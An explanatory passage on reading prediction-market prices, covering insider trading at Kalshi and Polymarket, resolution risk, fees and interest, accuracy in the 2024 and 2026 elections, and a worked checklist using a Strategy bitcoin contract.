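An exchange has to know who its customers are before it can keep insiders out. Kalshi checks its customers' identities and can compare their names with a list of candidates. On 31 August 2026 it disclosed that it had fined Laurie Buckhout, a Republican candidate for Congress in North Carolina, and suspended her from its exchange for three years for trading on her own race, as Levy reports. The suspension doesn't stop anyone from opening an anonymous wallet on Polymarket's international exchange.

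Outsiders can notice suspicious patterns in that exchange's public records, such as the new accounts that profited from bets on the Paris temperatures, but they usually need the company or the police to identify the accounts' owners. Kalshi has its customers' names, but outsiders can't see who made which trade, so they have to trust its surveillance.

Polymarket has increased its monitoring since Van Dyke's arrest, according to ABC News' *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026). By late August it had referred dozens of its traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026). Its American exchange has also hired former Justice Department and FBI officials to run enforcement and surveillance. A referral means only that the company found something suspicious, and the number of referrals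 doesn't measure how many insiders it missed.

Limiting how much each person can bet reduces the reward for cheating. At Van Dyke's alleged rate of return, a $1,000 limit would have reduced the payout from $400,000 to about $12,000. Dai and colleagues list such caps among the possible remedies for the bitcoin contract, along with averaging the price, choosing the closing moment at random and taxing bitcoin trades made just before settlement. But a limit per person requires identity checks, since someone could otherwise open several accounts. It also restricts honest traders with good information, which makes correcting a wrong price less profitable.

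The law on exchanges deals mainly with contract design. A CFTC-regulated exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and CFTC staff reaffirmed in a 2026 advisory that this applies to event contracts. One practical test is whether changing the outcome would cost more than someone could win by doing so. A national election passes easily, but a contract worth hundreds of thousands of dollars that depends on one thermometer or one person's edit to a map does not.

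That rule doesn't protect traders on Polymarket's international exchange, where the Paris bets took place, as Allyn (2026) reported for NPR. The Myrnohrad contract also predates Polymarket's American exchange. The most serious known cases of source tampering therefore happened where the American rule didn't apply, so they don't show how well it works.

Election officials have begun to make rules about betting by their own staff. Polling-place and county election workers in Pennsylvania already swear not to bet on the election. In Delaware County, outside Philadelphia, the elections director, Jim Allen, asked the county election board to add prediction market trading to the oath. Jared DeMarinis, Maryland's election administrator, said he would ask his state board for a similar requirement, according to Levy. Most poll workers know little that would help them predict a statewide result. But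 they handle the ballots and tallies that determine the payout, and a worker who had bet $500 on a close local race would give the losing side a reason to doubt an honest count.

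## Reading a price as evidence of what happened

After learning a contract's rules, who decides its outcome and how people might tamper with it, a reader still has to work out what the price implies about the event. The price combines the chance that the event happens with the chance that the decider rules correctly, and simple arithmetic can separate the two.

### The event and the ruling

A contract can resolve Yes in two ways. The event happens and the decider accepts it, or the event doesn't happen and the decider says Yes anyway, as UMA's voters did over Ukraine's minerals. Adding the two chances gives

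price ≈ P(event) × *a* + (1 − P(event)) × *b*

Here *a* is the chance that the contract resolves Yes if the event happened, and *b* is the chance that it resolves Yes if the event didn't. Rearranging gives

P(event) ≈ (price − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)

Suppose a contract trades at 80 cents. Its strict rules give the event only a 90% chance of being accepted if it happened, and there is a 5% chance of a mistaken Yes if it didn't. The probability that the event happened is then (0.80 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 88%. With different rules or error rates, the same price can imply a quite different probability.

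| Chance of Yes if the event happened (*a*) | Chance of Yes if it didn't (*b*) | Probability of the event at a price of 80 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 81% |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 88% |
| 0.85 | 0.02 | 94% |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 73% |

The top two rows fit most contracts, since traders dispute only about one in 320. The other rows matter when the wording is vague, the source has not reported a result, or the deadline is close to the event. No exchange publishes *a* and *b*, so a reader has to estimate them from the rules and the decider's past rulings. It is safer to try several plausible values and check whether the conclusion changes. If the price is above *a* or below *b*, either the estimates or the price is wrong.

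When everybody knows the event happened, P(event) is 1 and the price equals *a*, the chance that the exchange will pay. The 2006 missile contract traded at 33.5 out of 100 after the launch, so that price mainly measured this chance.

A high *b* can matter just as much. Before the count in Venezuela's 2024 election, Maduro traded at 75–80 cents although exit polls showed him losing. If traders gave him a one in five chance of really winning the vote, a price of 78 cents implies that *b*, the chance of a Yes after a real defeat, was about 0.7. On that assumption, most of his price reflected the chance that he would be falsely declared the winner and the market would accept the declaration.

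The formula also shows how strong a resolution is as evidence of what happened. In the 80-cent example, there is a 79% chance that the event happens and the contract resolves Yes, a 9% chance that it happens but the contract resolves No, and an 11% chance that it doesn't happen and the contract resolves No. If the contract resolves Yes, the chance that the event happened is therefore over 99%. If it resolves No, the chance is still 44%, because about 9 of the 20 percentage points for No come from cases in which the event happened but the decider rejected it. News that arrives before the resolution will change these figures, but under strict rules a Yes is strong evidence that the event happened, while a No may show only that the event didn't meet the contract's wording.

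### Waiting, fees and limits on stakes

Even if a market is certain to be settled correctly, its price can differ from the probability of the event because correcting the price costs money. At 5% annual interest, a dollar that is certain to arrive in 75 days is worth about 99 cents today, so nobody gains by paying 99.5 cents for it.

Buyers of Yes and No both have to wait for payment, so the delay creates a band of prices within which neither has a reason to trade, rather than simply lowering the price of Yes. The band is about 1 cent wide for a 75-day wait and nearly 5 cents wide for a year, whatever the true chance. With a 75-day wait and a true chance of 50%, for example, the price can sit anywhere from about 49.5 to 50.5 cents. An impossible event a year away can trade at 4 cents, because someone who bought No at 96 would earn less than the bank pays. An exchange that pays interest on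 open positions, as Kalshi did in 2024, removes most of this effect.

Fees widen the gap that can persist between a market's price and the true probability. Suppose an exchange keeps 10% of each profit and 5% of each withdrawal. A trader who buys No at 95 cents on an impossible event is owed 99.5 cents after the first fee and receives about 94.5 cents after the second. She loses about half a cent even though she was right, so the price of Yes can stay at 5 cents because traders would lose money by correcting it.

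Days before the 2026 midterms, Polymarket's prices for South Carolina's Senate race were 73% for the Republican, Darline Graham, and 28% for the Democrat, Annie Andrews, according to *Five Senate races that are tightening before midterms* (Rahman, 2026). These add up to 101%. A trader who could buy No on both at those prices would have paid 99 cents and collected at least a dollar, but a cent of profit is hardly worth the trouble. Dividing each price by the total gives 72% and 28%, which is a better reading of the market.

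Limits on stakes have a similar effect. The Iowa markets let a person risk at most $500. If others are offering 5,000 shares at 41 cents, a trader who knows the answer is Yes can buy only about 1,200 of them, and the price stays at 41 cents. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) analyzes the same problem in markets where software quotes the prices. There, a trader with limited money moves the price toward her own belief but may not reach it, so the final price is a mixture of her belief and the previous price.

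These costs matter most when a price is near zero or a dollar. Readers rarely change their minds over whether a contract is worth 60 or 61 cents, but they may read 4 cents as "unlikely" and zero as "did not happen". When a contract's date is far off, a price of a few cents is poor evidence that anyone seriously expects the event.

### What a price shows about traders' beliefs

Journalists often write that "the market thinks" an event has a 90% chance of happening. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), the economist Charles Manski asked what a price reveals about traders' opinions. He assumed what he thought might be the best case, in which each trader has a fixed budget and cares only about expected winnings, and optimistic traders are on average no richer or poorer than others.

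Under those assumptions, anyone who puts the chance above the price spends the whole budget on Yes, and everyone else spends theirs on No. Suppose 100 traders have a dollar each and the price is 90 cents. If 90 traders buy Yes, their $90 buys 100 contracts. The other ten buy No at 10 cents, and their $10 also buys 100 contracts, so the two sides match. If only 80 traders wanted Yes, they would demand about 89 Yes contracts while the other 20 demanded 200 No contracts, and the price would have to fall. The market balances only when the share of traders who put the chance above the price equals the price.

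So a price of 0.90 means that 90% of traders put the chance above 90%, but it doesn't show how far above. If those traders are nearly certain and the other 10% put the chance just under 90%, the average belief is about 0.99. If those traders put the chance just over 90% and the others think the event is impossible, the average is about 0.81. For a price *p*, the average belief can be anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². This range is widest at a price of 0.50, where the average can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

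Manski's example was a Tradesports contract on whether Saddam Hussein would be out of power by June 2003. It traded at 0.75 in October 2002, so traders' average estimate of the probability could have been anywhere from 56% to 94%. The range doesn't narrow if traders learn from the price, as long as none of them switches sides. If rich traders are more optimistic than poor ones, the price reflects how much money is behind each belief rather than how many traders hold it, as it did when one French trader bought heavily in October 2024.

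Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that prices are usually close to the average belief in a broad class of models. Manski assumed that traders stake everything whenever their belief differs from the price. If each trader instead buys or sells in proportion to that difference, as someone who dislikes large losses might, purchases and sales balance when the price equals the average belief. Real traders probably bet more like this than like Manski's traders, so his extremes are unlikely, though nobody can rule them out from a price alone.

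Another reply, in Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), calls Manski's paper "something of a red herring", because supporters of markets claim that the price is a good predictor, not that it averages opinions. This is a fair point, but it means that the case for trusting prices depends on the markets' track record, since Manski had shown that theory alone doesn't make a price a probability.

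### The record up to 2024

In the longest comparison, researchers checked 964 polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 against prices in the Iowa markets, and the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. These were mostly questions of vote share, so they don't test whether 90-cent contracts pay out 90% of the time. The comparison also favors the market because it uses unadjusted polls. A June poll measures what voters say in June, and a forecaster would adjust it because early leads tend to shrink.

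The case for prediction markets in 2024 usually starts with the presidential election. *Big Win for Prediction Markets* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2024) reports that before any polls closed, markets gave Trump about a 60% chance of winning, while most forecasting models were near 50–50 with a slight edge to Harris. Tangle's *Lessons from the election you could bet on* found that Kalshi's prices beat the polls in seven of eight key races, all but Michigan.

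This evidence is weak, because Trump's victory was only 1.2 times as probable under the markets' 60% as under the models' 50%. The eight races weren't independent tests either, since polls underestimated Trump nearly everywhere at once. Saiegh concluded instead, in *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, that prediction markets tended to overestimate Trump's chances and that options on the S&P 500 share index did better than either markets or polls, but a single victory can't settle that disagreement.

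Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, analyzed more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign, on which people had traded over $2 billion. On the eve of the election, the outcome priced as more likely turned out to be correct in 93% of the markets on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. These percentages don't rank the exchanges fairly, because each listed different questions and an exchange with many hard questions will score worse. Still, PredictIt was the smallest of the three and had the highest percentage, which is some evidence against treating money traded as a measure of reliability.

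Clinton and Huang also found that prices for identical contracts diverged between exchanges, and that opportunities for riskless profit peaked in the final two weeks, when most people were watching. Daily price changes were weakly related to one another or tended to reverse. If a rise one day is often followed by a fall the next, part of the rise was noise. An average price over several days is therefore safer to cite than one day's move, unless there was news.

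### The midterms of 2026

Comparisons of forecasts often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result. A forecast of 70% for the winner scores (1 − 0.70)², or 0.09, and a forecast of 30% for the winner scores 0.49. Zero is perfect, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

The *New York Times* found that for most of the midterm race, prediction markets did no better than election forecasts built on polls. The markets did better near election day, as the polls and forecasts went stale (quoted in Political Wire, *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?*, 2026). The *Times* scored individual races starting 90 days before the election (Morris, *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, 2026). Morris, who runs FiftyPlusOne and sells its forecasts, concedes that the markets beat his model on individual races in the final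 days.

The markets probably improve late in the campaign because traders can react to a new poll or a scandal within minutes. In the summer, traders have little to react to beyond the polls forecasters use.

The Democrats won both the House and the Senate in 2026. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) gives the final chances of a Democratic House as 98% in Morris's own model, 94.5% on Polymarket and 94% on Kalshi. For the Senate, his model gave the Democrats a 79% chance and the two exchanges about 76%. Differences this small on two events can't show which forecaster is better.

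Other scorers disagree about the ranking. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares Polymarket's prices on the day before the vote with forecasts from its own superforecasters, people chosen for their past accuracy. Over 16 races, the superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better. These averages assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished, and the gap is wider if she lost.

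Much of that lead comes from one close race in Iowa, the only state where the superforecasters and Polymarket favored different candidates. The superforecasters gave the Democrat, who won, a 52% chance, and Polymarket gave him 43%. If he had narrowly lost, the gap in average scores would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. The company that did the scoring also sells the superforecasters' forecasts.

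In *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, McClure (2026) found the reverse for the House, where Polymarket beat Nate Silver's model. McClure had expected the model to win and warns against generalising from one contest. On this evidence, late prices in well-known American races are about as good as the best forecasts.

### Six upsets, and what one of them proves

The same year also produced a run of well-publicised misses.

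| Contest in 2026 | Favorite | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky House primary, May | Thomas Massie | About 75% (Kalshi) | Lost |
| Los Angeles mayoral primary, June | Spencer Pratt, to reach the general election | About 75% | Came third |
| Wisconsin primary for governor, August | Francesca Hong | About 95% | Lost by under half a point |
| Brazilian presidential runoff, October | Flávio Bolsonaro | 83% the day before | Lost to Lula |
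| South Carolina Senate race, November | Darline Graham | 70% that afternoon | Lost to Annie Andrews |

The figures for the first three come from Grigera Naón. The sixth miss was in Serbia. In an article about how reliable market prices are, the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Political Wire, wrote that elections in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin "all polled as high as 90%" for candidates who lost. It evidently meant market prices, since the last Datafolha poll in Brazil was a tie, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Bettors Back Flávio Bolsonaro at 83%* (2026).

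In South Carolina the market and the polls agreed more closely than they seemed to. Rahman reports that Graham led the average of recent polls by 2.7 points. If polling averages in such races typically miss the final margin by 5 points in either direction, that lead gives about a 70% chance of winning. Reuters' *Democrat Andrews’ South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds* (2026) gives almost exactly that price for both exchanges on the afternoon of the vote. On the same assumption, Bolsonaro's 83% matches a lead of nearly 5 points, which a tied poll didn't support. His price had risen more than six points in a day. Traders may have trusted other polls or followed one another.

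Kalshi and Polymarket say that low-probability events happen frequently, and The Irish Times' *Lula’s shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed* (2026) makes the same argument about Brazil. We can see how far this argument goes by comparing two possibilities: the exchange is calibrated and its 95-cent favorites lose 5% of the time, or it is overconfident and they lose 15% of the time.

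Hong's defeat in Wisconsin is three times as probable if the exchange's 95-cent favorites win only 85% of the time as it is if they win 95% of the time, so it is evidence that the exchange is overconfident. Each 95-cent favorite who wins is weaker evidence against overconfidence, reducing its odds by a factor of 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.89, so ten wins almost exactly cancel one loss. Whether the year's results count against the exchange therefore depends on how many other 95-cent favorites won, and a list of upsets leaves them out.

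A proper test of calibration takes every contract that traded near 95 cents at a fixed time before the outcome and counts how many lost. Among 100 such contracts, a calibrated exchange will usually have one to nine losses, while an exchange whose 95-cent favorites have a true loss rate of 10% will usually have four to sixteen. These ranges overlap, so 100 contracts are often too few to distinguish the two. With 1,000 contracts, the ranges are roughly 36 to 64 and 81 to 119, which don't overlap.

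The contracts also have to be independent. If polls overstate Republican support by 3 points everywhere, prices in every close race will be wrong in the same direction, and 470 congressional seats will behave more like a few dozen separate events. Ten contracts on one candidate's margin of victory provide hardly any more evidence than one.

A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Polymarket's midterm forecasts were about 98% accurate, but high accuracy is much easier to achieve when most congressional seats are safe. If the results of 430 of the 470 races were certain, a forecaster who called those correctly and tossed a coin for the other 40 would get about 96% right.

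Calibration can mislead too. According to *Whether Is Not When*, 74% of Polymarket's settled Yes/No markets resolved No. Someone who priced Yes at 26 cents in every one of them would have been almost perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the markets that resolved Yes from those that resolved No.

Most of these tests are also limited because they compare prices with the exchange's own resolutions, which may differ from what happened. By this measure, the traders who sold the 2006 missile contract at 33.5 were good forecasters, because it paid nothing. This hardly matters for undisputed elections, but a market on war or diplomacy can score well by predicting how its contracts will be resolved rather than what will happen.

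### Prices after the vote

On election night, prices move with the count. The research head of a trading platform told Reuters that prediction markets "priced the midterm outcome within hours". Traders read the same county returns as everyone else, and a price of 97 cents at 9 p.m. includes their guess about the uncounted ballots. The price can signal the result before a newsroom calls it, but it isn't an independent source, since a mistake in the published returns would mislead both traders and newsrooms.

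Once the result is clear, P(event) approaches 1 or 0, and any remaining gap between the price and that value reflects doubt about the ruling, plus the costs of waiting and trading. In 2020, Betfair customers matched about £1 billion in further bets in the four weeks after the American networks called the race for Joe Biden. Every matched bet has someone on each side, so people were still betting on a Trump victory long after the count had gone against him.

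Suppose a Trump contract traded at 10 cents in late November. At 5% annual interest, the wait until the electors voted would explain a fraction of a cent, and fees perhaps a few cents. The rest would come from people who thought a court might reverse the result or Betfair might interpret its rule in an unexpected way, and from supporters who believed he had won. Some of the money of traders betting against Trump was also tied up in bets that Betfair hadn't settled, so fewer of them could afford to push the price down. It would have been a mistake to quote such a price as a 10% chance that Trump had received more votes in the disputed states, because the certified counts answered that question and traders had no better evidence.

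Prices adjust very quickly to events that are easy to confirm. For 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as strikes and ceasefires, *Whether Is Not When* measured the gap between the first qualifying web report and the moment the price reached 95 cents and stayed at or above it. The typical gap was two minutes. So a lasting jump to 95 cents is good evidence that a qualifying report has just appeared, although the report itself is better evidence of the event.

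But the researchers kept only events that a single report could settle, from markets that resolved Yes, and dropped any they couldn't date reliably. Such a sample leaves out contested cases like Strategy's bitcoin sale or the Iranian peace deal.

### Whether it will happen, and when

*Whether Is Not When* mainly asks if prices warn of events before anyone reports them, a use of Polymarket's odds that an article in a US Army intelligence bulletin had proposed. For each of the 208 events, the researchers took the most heavily traded contract that later resolved Yes and checked whether its price was at least 50 cents. They compared these events with 51 central-bank interest-rate decisions, whose dates are public in advance.

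| Time before the event | Geopolitical events at 50 cents or more | Rate decisions at 50 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 43% | 98% |
| One day | 56% | 100% |
| Six hours | 64% | – |
| One minute | 78% | – |

The average combines kinds of event with very different prices. A day ahead, the typical price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, which governments usually announce, and 32 cents for both military strikes and ceasefires. Part of the rise in the last hours may have followed an earlier report that the search missed.

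A low price before a strike can mean that traders expected it later, not that they thought it unlikely. On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, Polymarket's contract on a strike by 28 February traded at 20 cents, while the contracts for 31 March and 31 December traded at 63 and 75 cents. Traders thought a strike probable within the year but not within the week. Dividing 0.20 by 0.75 gives about 27%, the probability traders gave to a strike by the end of February if one happened in 2026 at all.

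A set of contracts like this, with one question and several deadlines, is called a deadline ladder. It can also be used to estimate the chance of a strike by dates between the deadlines. The chance of no strike was 80% by 28 February and 37% by 31 March. If the risk was the same each day in March, the chance of no strike by 15 March was about 55%, so traders in effect put the chance of a strike by then at about 45%.

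The researchers scored 282 ladders, first on whether the event happened and then on when. Only about one eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing, and nearly all of that came from days when traders already thought the event more likely than not. In the Iranian case, traders misjudged the date in both directions. The contract for a strike by 31 January reached 78 cents and resolved No. The one for 28 February fell from near 60 cents a month ahead to 7 cents the day before the strike.

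Tracking who is trading doesn't help much either. *Whether Is Not When* cites work by Joshua Mitts and Ofir, who describe reports that six new accounts earned about $1.2 million in the hours before the strike. But across all the ladders, adding recent purchases by new, large or previously successful accounts didn't improve predictions beyond what prices alone provided. Some insiders evidently trade, but too rarely or too late for their trades to give a useful warning.

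Reading the whole ladder gives better warnings than reading one contract. When each method caught half of the events that came within seven days, 26.5% of the ladder's warnings were right, compared with 21.1% of the single contract's. About three in four of the ladder's warnings were still false. A price of 75 cents on a distant deadline is therefore decent evidence that something is likely. A cheap contract on a near deadline is weak evidence that the event won't happen this week, and after the week ends, it is no evidence that the event didn't happen.

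### When the odds become an accusation

People who read a price as a certainty may conclude that someone cheated when the expected result doesn't happen. *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (AFP, in The Straits Times, 2026) describes how right-wing influencers cited Pratt's odds as evidence of fraud after the Los Angeles primary. Some of the posts spreading false claims carried labels showing a paid partnership with a prediction market company.

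A favorite's defeat doesn't show that the count was rigged. Suppose that before the vote there was one chance in 1,000 that somebody would rig the count against Pratt, and that rigging always succeeds. As a 75% favorite, Pratt would lose an honest election a quarter of the time, so his defeat raises the chance of fraud only to about one in 250. For a 95% favorite such as Hong, the chance rises to about one in 50. Both figures assume the price was accurate, and prices distorted by thin trading, a few large bettors or a stale poll are more common than rigged counts. In Venezuela, the betting odds had favored the man who lost the official count, but the evidence against that result was the tally sheets.

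Money gives some people a reason to spread the accusation. People holding losing contracts profit if the rules delay payout until lawsuits or certification are finished and the result changes, or if they can sell to somebody who believes the rumor. Rachel Moran of the University of Washington, whose research center began tracking misleading uses of the odds in 2026, told AFP that money creates "more reason to create these rumors". Jared DeMarinis, Maryland's elections chief, also worries that lopsided odds could keep people from voting. If a candidate's supporters stay home because the price is 95 cents, their absence could help change the result.

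Kalshi told its paid partners before the midterms not to question official results, and said it would drop any who alleged a rigged election without evidence. The rule doesn't cover unpaid accounts that post screenshots of the price. Kalshi also argues that its odds complement polls and guarantee nothing, which is true, but its "projections" on social media look much like a news organisation's calls. A broadcaster could reduce the confusion by showing "loses 1 time in 4" beside a 75% price and removing the odds once officials publish counts.

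### A checklist, applied to one price

In early June 2026, Yes shares traded at 12 cents in Polymarket's contract on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Someone who wants to know whether the company sold any can use the following steps to interpret the price.

1. Read the full rules and any later notes. Polymarket's note of 1 June had changed the question from whether Strategy sold by the deadline to whether anyone had confirmed a sale by then.

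2. Find out who decides. UMA's token holders would vote, and their record of following Polymarket's notes made *a* low even if the company had sold.

3. Check when the price dates from. These trades took place after the company had disclosed the sale, so the price can't be a forecast of whether it would sell.

4. Look at the money behind the price. People had traded over $60 million, so one small bettor probably hadn't set it, as one could in most congressional markets. The offers near 12 cents would be a better check than the total.

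5. Compare related contracts. The contracts with later deadlines paid Yes without a dispute, so the doubt was about the date and the proof, not about whether Strategy was selling.

6. Allow for waiting and fees. A vote lasts a few days, and at 5% a year that costs less than a tenth of a cent on the dollar. Neither delay nor fees can explain a gap of 88 cents.

7. Put the numbers into the formula. With the company's own filing in hand, P(event) is close to 1, so *a* is about 0.12. A reader who used 0.90 and 0.05 out of habit would get (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or an 8% chance of something that had already happened.

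8. Go to the record of the event and cite that. Strategy's filing dates the sale to May, and the 12 cents shows only how traders expected UMA's voters to rule.
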